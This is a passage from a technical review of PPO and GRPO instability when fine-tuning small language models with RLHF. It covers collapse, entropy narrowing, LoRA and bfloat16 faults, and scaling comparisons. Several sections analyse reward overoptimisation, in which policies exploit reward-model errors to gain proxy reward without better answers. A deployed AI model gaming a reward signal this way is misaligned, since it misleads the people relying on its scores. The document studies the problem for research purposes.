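Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe their attempts to get PPO working on OpenLLaMA-3B in an appendix to *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers in their data and used a KL penalty, but runs still collapsed and did not recover. The model would suddenly refuse to answer or stop in the middle of a sentence, the average answer became shorter, and the reward dropped.

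Lin and colleagues tried several settings while updating all the model's weights. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶, with two passes over each batch, gave the best compromise between learning and stability. Training was unstable with batches of 128 and 2,048, so they used 512. Small batches give noisy advantage estimates, but they don't explain why large ones failed. One possibility is that the code split each large batch into more gradient steps, so that by the last step the policy had moved far from the one that generated the answers.

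In runs by Lin and colleagues, lowering the KL coefficient β from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward, as theory predicts. Below 0.05, the policy collapsed before reaching its best reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. This pattern appeared across more than 20 runs, so it is better supported than most findings about β. The penalty can therefore prevent collapse, a benefit that comparing gold rewards at equal KL divergence would miss because a collapsed run never reaches the higher divergences. The limit of 0.05 is specific to their set-up, since the 1.2B runs of Gao and colleagues continued well past the peak in gold reward with no KL penalty.

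Lin and colleagues found in their logs that the value model's loss rose sharply before the collapse or at the same time. A sudden fall in reward makes the value model's predictions wrong, so its loss would rise even if something else had caused the collapse. Only the cases in which the loss rose first suggest that the value model was the cause. Raising the value model's learning rate, lowering it, or changing it every ten batches did not improve stability much.

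Restarting after a collapse worked better. They went back to the policy from three iterations earlier, replaced the value model with a fresh one, and trained only the value model for one iteration before continuing. The run usually collapsed again within 10 to 20 iterations, but it reached a much higher reward first, so the policy had evidently still been usable three iterations before the original collapse. This fits with a bad value model driving the collapse, but the restart also brought new samples. A fair test would have included restarts that kept the old value model.

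These PPO results come from one 3B model. The paper's 7B experiments used models trained with other methods, so they can't show whether a larger policy would have been more stable under PPO.

### Warning signs and the PPO-max recipe

Zheng and colleagues looked for other measurements that would reveal problems without constant human evaluation, because the reward and the training losses had looked healthy in their failed runs. The KL divergence, the length of the answers and their perplexity all changed markedly when the reward stopped matching human judgements. Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about the next token. A perplexity of 5 means that the policy is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

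Their 7B runs and the 3B runs of Lin and colleagues failed differently, so the warning signs differed too.

| | Zheng and colleagues, 7B | Lin and colleagues, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Keeps rising; some answers get extreme scores | Drops suddenly |
| Answer length | Grows | Shrinks |
| Text | Fixed patterns with low perplexity | Refusals and unfinished sentences |
| Value model's loss | Looks normal | Rises before or during the drop |

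The 7B runs overoptimised, while the 3B runs collapsed. An alarm triggered only by longer answers would miss the collapse, so it makes sense to monitor for rapid changes in answer length in either direction. Reading a few random answers from each batch takes little time and would have revealed both problems.

Zheng and colleagues then tested stabilising techniques and combined the best into a recipe called PPO-max. Several parts act directly on the feedback loop. PPO-max normalises rewards using their running mean and variance and clips extreme values, so a few outliers can't dominate an update. It trains the value model before PPO starts and clips its loss. It also limits the overall gradient to limit the size of any single step, and keeps the training data recent by using a small buffer of stored answers. The recipe also includes a KL penalty and mixes in ordinary pretraining text to protect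 the model's general language ability.

Training with PPO-max stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On held-out English prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, human judges preferred the resulting model 62% of the time and the SFT model 5% of the time. On prompts testing helpfulness, they preferred the PPO-max model 44% of the time and the SFT model 30% of the time.

The separate tests suggest that some parts matter more than others. Normalising and tightly clipping the rewards made training look stable, but length, perplexity and KL divergence kept drifting in the same direction as before, though more slowly. Only a penalty on the KL divergence or on low entropy kept training stable for long. Some techniques also interfered with each other, such as clipping the value loss while restricting the advantages, so adding every available stabiliser is not safe. Zheng and colleagues aimed for stability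 more than for the best final model, and they did not test the recipe at other model sizes.

### When the outputs narrow

In some runs, the policy's outputs lose variety long before the text breaks down. Researchers usually track this with entropy, the average uncertainty in the policy's next-token probabilities. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained reasoning models with GRPO. In a run without a KL penalty or other countermeasure, entropy fell sharply early on and stayed low. Adding a KL penalty preserved more entropy and kept the policy from drifting uncontrollably.

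Low entropy slows further learning because PPO improves a policy by comparing the answers it samples, and near-identical answers leave little to compare. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a policy in this state as resistant to updates from its training data. Rescaling the advantages makes the problem worse, because noise dominates them as the real differences between answers shrink. Swings in entropy can also be a bad sign. *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Pan and colleagues) links these swings and unstable gradients to a policy that has moved too far from the one that generated its data.

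Clipping may contribute to the narrowing. When a token has a positive advantage, clipping stops a rare token from rising beyond 1.2 times its old probability, but a token that already has probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Common choices can therefore take over in a few batches, while rare ones need many batches to become common. Researchers have not agreed on a main cause. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists clipping among several proposed causes, along with model architecture and training dynamics, and proposes another, a gradual build-up of variance over long runs.

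*Escaping Policy Contraction* (ICLR 2026) measures the narrowing more directly. Its "support retention ratio" is the share of the SFT model's answers that still have a non-negligible probability under the trained policy. If the SFT model writes 100 answers and the trained policy would still plausibly write 40 of them, the ratio is 0.4. The paper's remedy, CaPPO, combines the gradients for reward, entropy and KL divergence into an update intended to improve all three, and a controller steers entropy towards a target. On four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, CaPPO raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 and the win rate by 2 to 4 points compared with PPO.

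So at these sizes PPO discards more variety than it needs to for good answers. Some loss is unavoidable because optimising the KL-penalised objective reduces variety. If two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores a point lower, the optimal policy at commonly used values of β almost never produces the lower-scoring one. A low ratio may therefore mean that the policy is close to this optimum, not that training has gone wrong. Without results below 7B, it is also unclear whether small policies lose variety faster.

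Another option is to add an entropy bonus to the reward, but training is sensitive to its settings. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, changing the limit on the bonus by only 10% made training fail, and a well-tuned bonus had no obvious advantage over a KL penalty.

### Collapse without a value model

Value-model errors can't be the whole explanation, because methods that have no value model also collapse. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, using Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. GRPO scored each of eight answers to a question by how far its reward was above or below the group's average. The models were trained on 7,500 mathematics problems. An automatic check gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so there was also no learned reward model for the policy to exploit.

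The experiments used asynchronous training, in which some GPUs write answers while others update the policy. This saves time, but the answers come from an out-of-date copy of the policy. A fresh copy replaces it after every *S* updates. Song and colleagues varied *S* and the learning rate η, and counted a run as collapsed when its average training reward fell abruptly and severely. The table shows how many updates each run had made when it collapsed.

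| Learning rate η | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on *S*η, the product of the interval between copies and the learning rate. Every run was stable when this product was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval therefore calls for roughly halving the learning rate.

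All nine collapsed runs failed when the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate reached 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, whatever the value of *S*. Lowering the learning rate therefore only delayed the collapse of an unstable run. At *S* = 16, cutting the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ postponed the collapse from update 32 to update 160. A researcher who stopped at update 100 would have concluded that the lower rate had solved the problem, especially since the unstable 3B runs could improve on both training and test problems before they failed.

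To check that the stable runs were not just slow to collapse, Song and colleagues trained the 3B model at *S* = 32 with four learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁸. By the budget rule, an unstable run would have collapsed after 400 to 640 updates, but all four were still stable after about 1,400. For this model, the stability boundary therefore lies where the product of *S* and the learning rate is between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

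Song and colleagues explain both rules with a different feedback loop, in which out-of-date answers bias each update. They prove that, under certain conditions, this bias is at most proportional to *S*η. In their model, if the bias is strong enough and reinforces the policy's recent movement, the policy keeps drifting in one direction. The AdamW optimiser rescales each gradient by its recent size, so the distance the policy moves per update depends mainly on the learning rate. The policy therefore drifts too far for old answers to be a useful guide once the learning rates of its updates add up to a roughly fixed total. This explanation fits the results well, but the experiments did not measure the drift itself.

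They also tracked how closely each gradient matched the direction of the previous one. Near the boundary, this measure fell to the level of a stable run and rose again only shortly before the collapse. It therefore gave little time to intervene, and a long period at the stable level did not mean the run was safe.

Ordinary PPO has a milder form of the same problem when it takes several gradient steps on one batch. The number of steps then plays a role similar to *S*, which might explain why Lin and colleagues' largest batches failed. The numerical limits won't carry over, since even within this study, an 8B Qwen3 model trained on different problems had twice the budget.

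The 1B and 3B models gave identical tables, with the same runs collapsing at the same points despite the threefold difference in size. The timing allows the more precise comparison. On Song and colleagues' model of the process, both budgets must lie between 2.88 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so they differ by at most 11%. The boundary is less certain, because the tests of the 1B model leave a factor-of-two gap between its stable and unstable products. Most settings also had only one run. The exception was the 3B model at *S* = 32, where runs with three random seeds collapsed at exactly the same points.

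This kind of collapse seems to depend much more on the learning rate and the age of the data than on whether the policy has 1 or 3 billion parameters. But the experiment had no learned reward model and no value model, and a small backbone could make PPO less stable through either.

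## Training policies below 500 million parameters

The smallest policy in the GRPO collapse experiments had 1 billion parameters. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) ran PPO on five much smaller models. Three came from the Pythia family (70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and two from SmolLM2, a newer family of small open models (135 and 360 million). They trained each model on three text datasets, TinyStories (simple children's stories), CNN/DailyMail (news articles) and Wikitext-103 (text from Wikipedia).

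Haque and colleagues created the preference pairs without human judgements, using real text as the preferred answer and making the rejected one by cutting a sentence in half, shuffling the sentences, or swapping in text from another example. PPO then ran for 250 steps of 32 answers each, or 8,000 answers per run, compared with a million in the summarisation runs of Huang and colleagues. Apart from the size of the trainable add-on described below, all fifteen runs used the same settings.

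Haque and colleagues identify three faults that could explain PPO's reputation for instability at this size: weights that silently stay frozen, numerical errors in the importance ratio, and collapse caused by reward-model errors. They argue that, once these are fixed, success depends more on a fluent starting model and an informative reward than on parameter count.

### Adapters that never train

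To save memory, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For each weight matrix *W*₀ that LoRA adapts, the adapter has two thin matrices, *A* and *B*, and the model computes with

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where *r*, the rank, sets the adapter's size and α is a fixed scaling factor. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million weights, but a rank-8 adapter for it has only 16,000.

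The first fault occurs when the PPO code loads the adapter trained during supervised fine-tuning as its starting point. Some versions of the adapter software mark the loaded weights as not trainable. The policy still generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the code computes a loss, but the optimiser has no policy weights to change.

A run with a frozen policy looks like one that has learned nothing because of noisy advantages or a low learning rate. The KL divergence can be used to distinguish them. If the policy is frozen and the reference policy is the same model, every log-ratio is zero apart from rounding, even in a single sampled answer. A low learning rate gives small but nonzero values. Comparing the adapter's weights before and after one update is an even simpler check.

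Haque and colleagues fix this by calculating *W* once and storing it as the new base model. They then attach a fresh adapter whose product *BA* starts at zero, so the policy is initially identical to the SFT model. A frozen copy of the merged model serves as the reference policy. Merging also avoids a subtler mistake in code that gets its reference policy by switching the adapter off. Without the merge, this would give the original pretrained model instead of the SFT model.

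This fault does not depend on model size, so a 70-billion-parameter policy would freeze in the same way. Haque and colleagues note that at larger scales one can mark the adapter's weights as trainable again after loading.

### Importance ratios in bfloat16

The second fault involves bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by storing only seven bits of a number's fractional part. Between 4 and 8 in magnitude, it can represent only multiples of 1/32. If an update raises a token's log-probability from −5.02 to −5.01, the true importance ratio is 1.010, but bfloat16 rounds the two log-probabilities to −5.03125 and −5, which gives a ratio of 1.032. If the log-probability rises from −5.01 to −5.00 instead, both values round to −5 and the change disappears.

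Haque and colleagues report that in models below 200 million parameters, probability ratios exceeded a million during the first optimisation steps and crashed the training. They blame bfloat16 rounding, but rounding the log-probabilities can't be the whole explanation. A ratio of a million needs two log-probabilities that differ by 13.8. Rounding can produce an error that large only when they are below about −2,000, and the policy would never sample such an unlikely token. Rounding errors inside the network may have built up, or the code that generated the text may not have matched the code that scored it. Unlikely tokens make either problem worse, because a small absolute error in a tiny probability can be a large relative error. The RLHF Book shows a recent experiment in which per-token ratios exploded at low probabilities.

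The formula in the paper divides by the token's probability under the SFT model instead of the policy that generated the batch. This is probably a misprint, because Haque and colleagues used TRL, a popular open library for this kind of training, and the loss function described in its documentation, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, takes the old log-probabilities as an input.

They fix this by using 32-bit numbers throughout the PPO loop. This is sensible at these sizes, since even the 410-million-parameter model takes up only 1.6 gigabytes per copy. But they did not test precision separately, so it's unclear whether very small models are more vulnerable to overflow. Huang and colleagues trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters in mixed precision, which uses bfloat16 for much of the arithmetic, and reported no such overflow. However, mixed precision usually keeps the most sensitive calculations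 in 32 bits, so the two set-ups may differ in more than model size.

### Guarding against collapse

The third fault starts when the reward model gives a few answers extreme scores. These produce very large advantages, which push the policy towards text that the reference policy would hardly ever generate, until the output becomes incoherent. Haque and colleagues added three safeguards.

Reward whitening subtracts the batch's average score from each score and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The result is then limited to between −3 and 3. Suppose 31 answers have scores with a standard deviation of 1, and one more answer exploits an error to score 50 points above their average. The standard deviation of the whole batch is then about 8.8, so whitening shrinks the differences between the other 31 answers to about a ninth. The limit lowers the exploit's reward to 3, but that is still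 by far the highest in the batch.

Huang and colleagues tested a version of reward whitening that rescales the rewards but keeps their average. It made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. Among summaries of similar length, whitening made little difference to GPT-3.5's preference.

The second safeguard skips a mini-batch (here, four answers) if its average importance ratio exceeds 5. TRL already had a similar check with a default threshold of 10. In a mini-batch of 200 tokens, one token with a ratio of 1,000 would trigger the new limit, but a ratio of 1.5 on every token would not, although that would be a very large update. The third safeguard saves the trainable weights before each update and restores them if any become infinite or undefined, so it would not catch a policy that writes nonsense with finite weights.

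The last two safeguards therefore protect mainly against numerical errors. Whitening and the KL penalty have to deal with most reward-model errors.

Haque and colleagues tested their fixes on only one model and one dataset, Pythia-70M and TinyStories. Passing the fine-tuned adapter straight to the PPO code did not change the reward at all. Making the weights trainable by hand, without a reference policy, crashed the run on the first mini-batch. With all the fixes, the run completed its 250 steps.

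This is good evidence for the frozen adapter, but not for the other two faults. The second version lacked several things that the third had, so the comparison can't show which of them prevented the crash. The crash also came too early for the policy to have learned to exploit the reward model. The full version finished, but its reward fell by 0.075. The test therefore shows that the fixes let a run finish, but not that they help it learn. No run in the paper demonstrates a collapse caused by reward-model errors.

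### A KL target that may not have mattered

The effect of the KL penalty is also unclear. The runs used an adaptive controller for β, and the paper gives the controller's target as an average of 6 nats per token. At that target, a typical token would be about 400 times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy, and the total for a 50-token answer would be 300 nats.

The policies seem to have stayed far closer to the reference model than that. PPO raised perplexity by at most about 12% in any run, or roughly 0.1 nats per token. Perplexity does not directly measure KL divergence, but the policies would almost certainly never have reached a target of 6 nats per token, so the controller would have kept lowering β throughout the run.

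The KL target more likely applied to the whole answer. TRL's default target is 6, the same number Ziegler and colleagues used for whole answers. In its guide to TRL's training logs, Hugging Face calculates the total penalty by multiplying the logged KL divergence by β, which also suggests that the divergence is summed over the answer.

The distinction may have made little difference in such short runs. In the version of the controller that Huang and colleagues describe in an earlier guide, *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), each batch changes β by at most

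$$0.2 \times \frac{\text{number of answers in the batch}}{\text{horizon}}$$

TRL's default horizon is 10,000, so with 32 answers per batch, β can change by at most 0.064% per step. Over 250 steps, it could fall by at most 15% or rise by at most 17%. If Haque and colleagues kept this default, β was nearly constant whatever the KL target meant, which would contradict their statement that the target was one of the two main controls on convergence.

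### Other faults that look like instability

Dropout is another setting that can make a healthy PPO run look unstable. It randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which often helps in supervised learning. In PPO, it makes two passes over the same text give different log-probabilities even if the weights haven't changed. This makes the KL penalty unreliable and moves the importance ratios away from 1 before the first update, so Huang and colleagues turn dropout off.

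Suppose dropout adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each log-probability. The difference in a token's log-probability between two passes then has a standard deviation of 0.28, and nearly half the ratios fall outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping would remove about a quarter of the tokens from the first gradient step because of noise alone.

Adapters have their own dropout setting, which is easy to overlook. Haque and colleagues set it to zero. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026), which trains a Mistral model with PPO and LoRA, sets it to 0.05. A nonzero value causes problems if dropout is active when the code computes the log-probabilities.

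A policy that never learns to stop can also receive nearly arbitrary rewards if its answers hit the length limit and the code reads the score at the last token. The reward model's training loss applies only to the score at the end-of-text token, so its output at any other token is essentially undefined. In one summary from a 1-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues show a score of 0.65 at the end token but scores as low as −7.04 earlier in the same answer. The reward curve may therefore drop or swing wildly even though the reward model is working as designed.

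If a small model fails to end its responses during PPO, the cause may lie in supervised fine-tuning. Training code pads the texts in a batch to the same length and excludes the padding tokens from the loss. Many projects use the end-of-text token for padding, so the real end tokens are excluded too and the model never learns to produce one. The example code in Hugging Face's documentation sets the padding token this way. That example runs PPO on GPT-2 without supervised fine-tuning, so it is unaffected, but copying the line into fine-tuning code could cause the problem. Using a separate padding token avoids it.

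Giving unfinished answers a fixed score of −1, as Huang and colleagues do, also helps, but only if ordinary answers score higher than that. In Haque and colleagues' runs with Pythia-160M, the SFT model's answers scored about −8.5 on average, so a fixed score of −1 would strongly reward the policy for never stopping. The reward model's scores first need to be shifted so that ordinary answers score above −1.

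In their earlier guide, Huang and colleagues found an optimiser fault that was worse in the larger of two models. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients plus a small constant. PyTorch and TensorFlow apply this constant differently. With the same setting, it is about thirty times smaller in PyTorch at the first step, which makes early updates larger. On identical recorded data, the largest importance ratio over the first two epochs was 1.81 with PyTorch's version and 1.23 with TensorFlow's. Switching versions made little difference to the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), but GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) had much larger spikes in KL divergence with PyTorch's version, reaching 17.5 nats with one random seed.

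### Fluency or size?

Haque and colleagues argue for what they call the "capacity-headroom hypothesis": a fluent starting model writes text similar to the reward model's training data, which keeps the scores meaningful, while a less fluent model receives a reward signal that is hardly distinguishable from noise. Bai and colleagues had suggested a similar out-of-distribution problem for small policies. As a rule of thumb, Haque and colleagues recommend PPO only if the SFT model's perplexity is below 20. Between 20 and 50, they suggest first improving the fine-tuning data or using a larger adapter, and above 50 they expect no benefit.

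The table lists all fifteen runs in order of starting perplexity. The reward change is the average score after PPO minus the average score before it.

| Starting perplexity | Policy | Text | Reward change | Estimated win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | SmolLM2-360M | Stories | +0.724 | 59.7% |
| 6.5 | Pythia-410M | Stories | +1.355 | 59.9% |
| 7.0 | SmolLM2-135M | Stories | +0.226 | 53.0% |
| 12.7 | SmolLM2-360M | News | −0.001 | 50.0% |
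| 13.5 | Pythia-160M | Stories | +0.238 | 52.8% |
| 16.2 | Pythia-410M | News | −0.259 | 45.9% |
| 16.7 | SmolLM2-360M | Wikipedia | +0.272 | 56.5% |
| 18.8 | SmolLM2-135M | News | −0.194 | 47.1% |
| 24.4 | SmolLM2-135M | Wikipedia | +0.015 | 50.3% |
| 25.4 | Pythia-410M | Wikipedia | −1.043 | 39.9% |
| 29.4 | Pythia-160M | News | −0.198 | 45.6% |
| 51.4 | Pythia-70M | Stories | −0.075 | 48.6% |
| 53.5 | Pythia-160M | Wikipedia | +0.044 | 50.5% |
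| 70.3 | Pythia-70M | News | −0.187 | 45.7% |
| 115.1 | Pythia-70M | Wikipedia | −0.062 | 48.6% |

All five gains above 0.2 came from models with a perplexity below 20, but three of the eight runs below that threshold, all on news, gained nothing. The exact threshold also has little support, because Haque and colleagues chose it after seeing these results, and a threshold of 17 would have included the same five gains.

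Across the table, fluency predicts the results better than size. The rank correlation between perplexity and reward change is −0.55, while the correlation between parameter count and reward change is 0.12. However, Pythia-410M has a big effect on the second figure because it had the largest gain and the two largest losses.

Fluency is hard to separate from size, because within each family the larger models are more fluent on every text. On TinyStories, the reward change rises in exact order of parameter count, from Pythia-70M to Pythia-410M, while SmolLM2-360M is more fluent than Pythia-410M but gained less. The kind of text matters too. Four of the five story runs gained more than 0.2, compared with one of the ten runs on news and Wikipedia. Stories may be easier to improve with this kind of reward.

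The fairest comparisons are between models of similar size from different families. SmolLM2-135M is much more fluent than Pythia-160M on all three texts, yet their win rates differ by at most 1.5 percentage points. SmolLM2-360M is also more fluent than Pythia-410M, and its win rate is nearly the same on stories but 4 points higher on news and nearly 17 points higher on Wikipedia. Fluency may help with harder text, though most of the evidence comes from one bad Pythia run.

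Even these comparisons are imperfect, because the two families divide text into tokens differently. If a passage has a total log-probability of −300, its perplexity is about 20 when the tokenizer splits it into 100 tokens but about 12 when it splits it into 120, so a threshold of 20 isn't equally strict for both families. The paper is also inconsistent about whether perplexity is measured on the models' own output or on reference text. The difference matters because a model that repeats itself can have low perplexity on its own output without being fluent.

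### Was the reward informative?

The fluent models may have failed to improve on news because the reward was uninformative. Haque and colleagues do not report how accurately their reward models ranked pairs, so they can't show that the reward was less informative on news. Without that measurement, the explanation is hard to disprove, because it could account for any fluent model that fails to improve.

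One clue is that the SFT answers' scores varied least on news for four of the five models. With SmolLM2-360M, the standard deviation was 1.09 on news, 1.28 on Wikipedia and 2.25 on stories. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that policies learn slowly when their answers receive similar scores. The evidence is only suggestive, because these figures also include differences between prompts.

The synthetic pairs may be part of the problem. A reward model can learn to recognise shuffled sentences or off-topic text without learning what makes one competent news article better than another. If the policy rarely makes those mistakes, the reward model will give its answers similar scores. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that human comparisons might provide a stronger signal for complex text.

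### How much the gains mean

The win rates do not come from direct comparisons. Haque and colleagues estimate them from the average scores and standard deviations:

$$\text{win rate} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{PPO}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{SFT}}^2}}\right)$$

Δ is the reward change, the two σs are the standard deviations of the scores after and before PPO, and Φ converts the result into a probability under a normal distribution. For Pythia-410M on stories, Δ is 1.355 and the denominator is 5.41, which gives the best win rate in the study, 59.9%. The formula is for independent scores, but both models answered the same prompts. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the same reward change would imply a win rate of about 64%, so the estimates may be somewhat too close to 50%.

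A bigger problem is that the judge was the reward model that PPO had been optimising. All the gains are in proxy reward, so they could reflect overoptimisation rather than better answers. On Wikipedia text, SmolLM2-360M's reward score rose by 0.272, but its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the real text, fell from 0.206 to 0.141. Overlap also fell in three of the four story runs with reward gains above 0.2. Lower overlap doesn't prove that the answers got worse, since a good story can continue in many ways, but it is a reason to have people or an independent model check them.

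Three of the gains were statistically significant: Pythia-410M and SmolLM2-360M on stories, and SmolLM2-360M on Wikipedia. The last would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing fifteen runs. The two clear gains therefore came from the two largest models on the easiest text, which is only weak support for the idea that model size matters little. Pythia-410M's decline on Wikipedia was also clearly significant.

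These tests measure only the variation between 200 prompts. Each setting had one training run, so they can't show whether another random seed would give the same result. That matters because two of Huang and colleagues' four 1-billion-parameter runs badly overoptimised, even though all four used the same settings. Repeating the experiment would take little compute, as all fifteen runs took about 16 GPU-hours in total. Longer runs would also be useful, since 250 steps may have been too few for larger gains or a collapse to appear.

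Haque and colleagues also compare their models with publicly available instruction-tuned ones. On stories, SmolLM2-360M scored 2.41 after PPO, against 1.35 for the official instruction-tuned version. Their model was already ahead before PPO, scoring 1.69 after supervised fine-tuning. On news, the official version scored higher, at 3.08 against 2.36. At 135 million parameters, the official version scored higher on both stories and news.

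## Whether the problems grow as the policy shrinks

Haque and colleagues trained no policy larger than 410 million parameters, so their runs can't show whether PPO gets easier with larger policies. Several other groups have compared policies of different sizes. The smaller ones often do worse, but many of these experiments also shrink the reward model. When the reward model stays the same, the results are mixed. One set of PPO runs was less stable at small sizes, another overoptimised to the same extent at both sizes tested, and in some other experiments the larger policies exploited a flawed reward more.

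### Small policies facing a large reward model

Bai and colleagues made the widest comparison, using policies of seven sizes, each about four times as large as the one before. Five of the seven had roughly 3 billion parameters or fewer. They trained each size with PPO twice, once against a 52B reward model and once against a reward model of the policy's own size. To detect overoptimisation, they split the preference data in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They optimised the policy against a reward model from one half and checked its progress with reward models from the other. This check can miss errors that the two sets of reward models share.

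Bai and colleagues found the smaller models generally harder to stabilise, and stopped some runs early because of instability. They don't report how many runs were unstable at each size, so it's unclear whether the difficulty grows steadily as models shrink or starts below a certain size.

They suspect that the small policies' answers were out of distribution for the reward models. Nearly all the preference data compared answers from 52B models, so the reward models had been trained on little text like that of a much smaller model. The policies were first trained to match a 52B model's next-token probabilities, but a small network can copy a large one only roughly.

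According to this explanation, a policy's size affects stability only by creating a mismatch between the policy and the preference data. If it is right, a 200-million-parameter policy should train more stably against a reward model trained on its own answers. Bai and colleagues did not test this. Razin and colleagues' 1B experiments offer some support, because a reward model trained on the policy's own answers ranked them more accurately than one trained on other models' answers. But they measured accuracy, and a reward model can be inaccurate without making training unstable.

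Two settings may also have contributed. The KL coefficient was 0.001, which barely restrained the policies, so unreliable scores could change them a lot. Each policy's learning rate was 1% of its pretraining rate, and developers usually pretrain small models at higher rates, so the small policies probably took larger steps. In Song and colleagues' GRPO experiments, the learning rate was one of the two settings that determined whether a run collapsed. Long answers were not a cause, since these runs limited answers to 32 tokens.

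In other ways the small policies behaved much like the large ones. For much of each run, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. When the same reward models trained and evaluated every policy, the lines for different sizes were roughly parallel, so policies gained about the same reward for the same increase along the KL axis. At every size, the two sets of reward models gave similar scores early in training and diverged later. Human raters also found that RLHF improved policies with fewer than about a billion parameters, more than fifty times smaller than the 52B model, so small policies could learn from PPO, though less reliably than large ones.

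After RLHF, average scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, without worked examples in the prompt, fell for small models but rose for the 13B and 52B models. Bai and colleagues expect this is partly because large models forget less when fine-tuned. They warn against extrapolating from small models to large ones, but extrapolating from large to small can also mislead, because a recipe that leaves a 52B model's abilities intact may damage those of a 1B model.

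### When the reward model shrinks too

In the second set of runs, where each reward model was the same size as its policy, the policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on a 52B reward model. The policy sizes were the same in both sets, so the extra harm must have come from the smaller reward models. The comparison somewhat favours the first set, because its policies were also trained against a 52B reward model.

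Huang and colleagues also used a reward model the same size as the policy. They ran PPO with four random seeds at each of three Pythia sizes, and the two runs that badly overoptimised were both at 1B. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a KL divergence of 85 nats is at least 1.6 nats per token. A typical token was therefore about five times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model. These two runs won less than 20% of their comparisons with human-written summaries, while the best 6.9B run won nearly 80%.

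The penalty for drifting 50 and 85 nats took only about 2.5 and 4.25 points off the two runs' reward, and their higher scores more than made up for it. On the validation summaries, the 1B reward models' highest score was about 6.2 points above their average. The gap was 5.0 points at 2.8B and 7.0 at 6.9B, so the larger policies could also have drifted this far and still raised their reward. The difference at 1B was that PPO found bad text that the reward models scored highly.

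The reward models may also be part of the problem. GPT-3.5 judged the finished summaries, and the 1B reward models had matched GPT-3.5's choice on only about 40% of pairs. A policy that optimises such a reward model could lose comparisons even if PPO works perfectly.

The pattern could also be due to chance. If two failures were distributed at random among twelve runs, both would be in the four 1B runs one time in eleven.

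All three sizes used the same learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO. Large models usually need lower learning rates than small ones, so a rate that was too high should have destabilised the 6.9B runs first. But the same rate may have been too low for the 1B reward models, leaving them undertrained and easier to exploit. The experiment did not train a 1B policy against the 6.9B reward model, which would have shown how much of the problem came from the policy.

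### Changing only the policy

In a cleaner test, Gao and colleagues used PPO to train policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, without a KL penalty. They got similar results when they repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. This suggests that the larger policy did not exploit the reward model's errors sooner, although one might expect it to. The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training.

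If the law for the gold reward holds for both policies, the large policy's lower peak at the same distance means that its constants *a* and *b* are both smaller by the same factor. For example, suppose *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5 for the small policy, and *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4 for the large one. The small policy gains at most 1.36 and the large one 1.09. Both reach their peak at 7.4 nats, so training should stop at that distance for either policy, and both lose their whole gain by 55 nats.

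The 6B policy did move more slowly than the 1.2B policy, with a lower KL divergence after the same number of PPO steps. Without a penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the small policy's divergence is 50% higher at any given step, it reaches the peak in 82% of the steps that the large policy needs. Training both for the same number of steps could therefore overoptimise the small policy before the large one. This might explain some of small policies' bad reputation, and comparing runs by KL divergence instead of by step would correct for it.

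Gao and colleagues suggest that RLHF mostly reweights the outputs the starting policy already produces. On this view, a larger policy models the human demonstrations better but exploits the reward model's errors no more than a smaller one does.

The two experiments measured different things, so this result need not contradict the instability that Bai and colleagues saw. A policy can be hard to keep stable and still overoptimise at the usual distance in the runs that stay stable. The preference data also differed. Gao and colleagues trained their reward models on pairs of answers written by the policy itself, so there was probably much less mismatch than when a small policy is trained against a reward model that learned from a 52B model's answers.

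Gao and colleagues note that they tested only two policy sizes, 1.2B and 6B parameters. Their results are good evidence that shrinking the policy from 6B to 1.2B does not by itself make overoptimisation worse, but we can infer little from them about a 135-million-parameter policy that can barely write a coherent paragraph.

### Methods that train on preferences directly

Some of the most striking evidence against small policies comes from methods other than PPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

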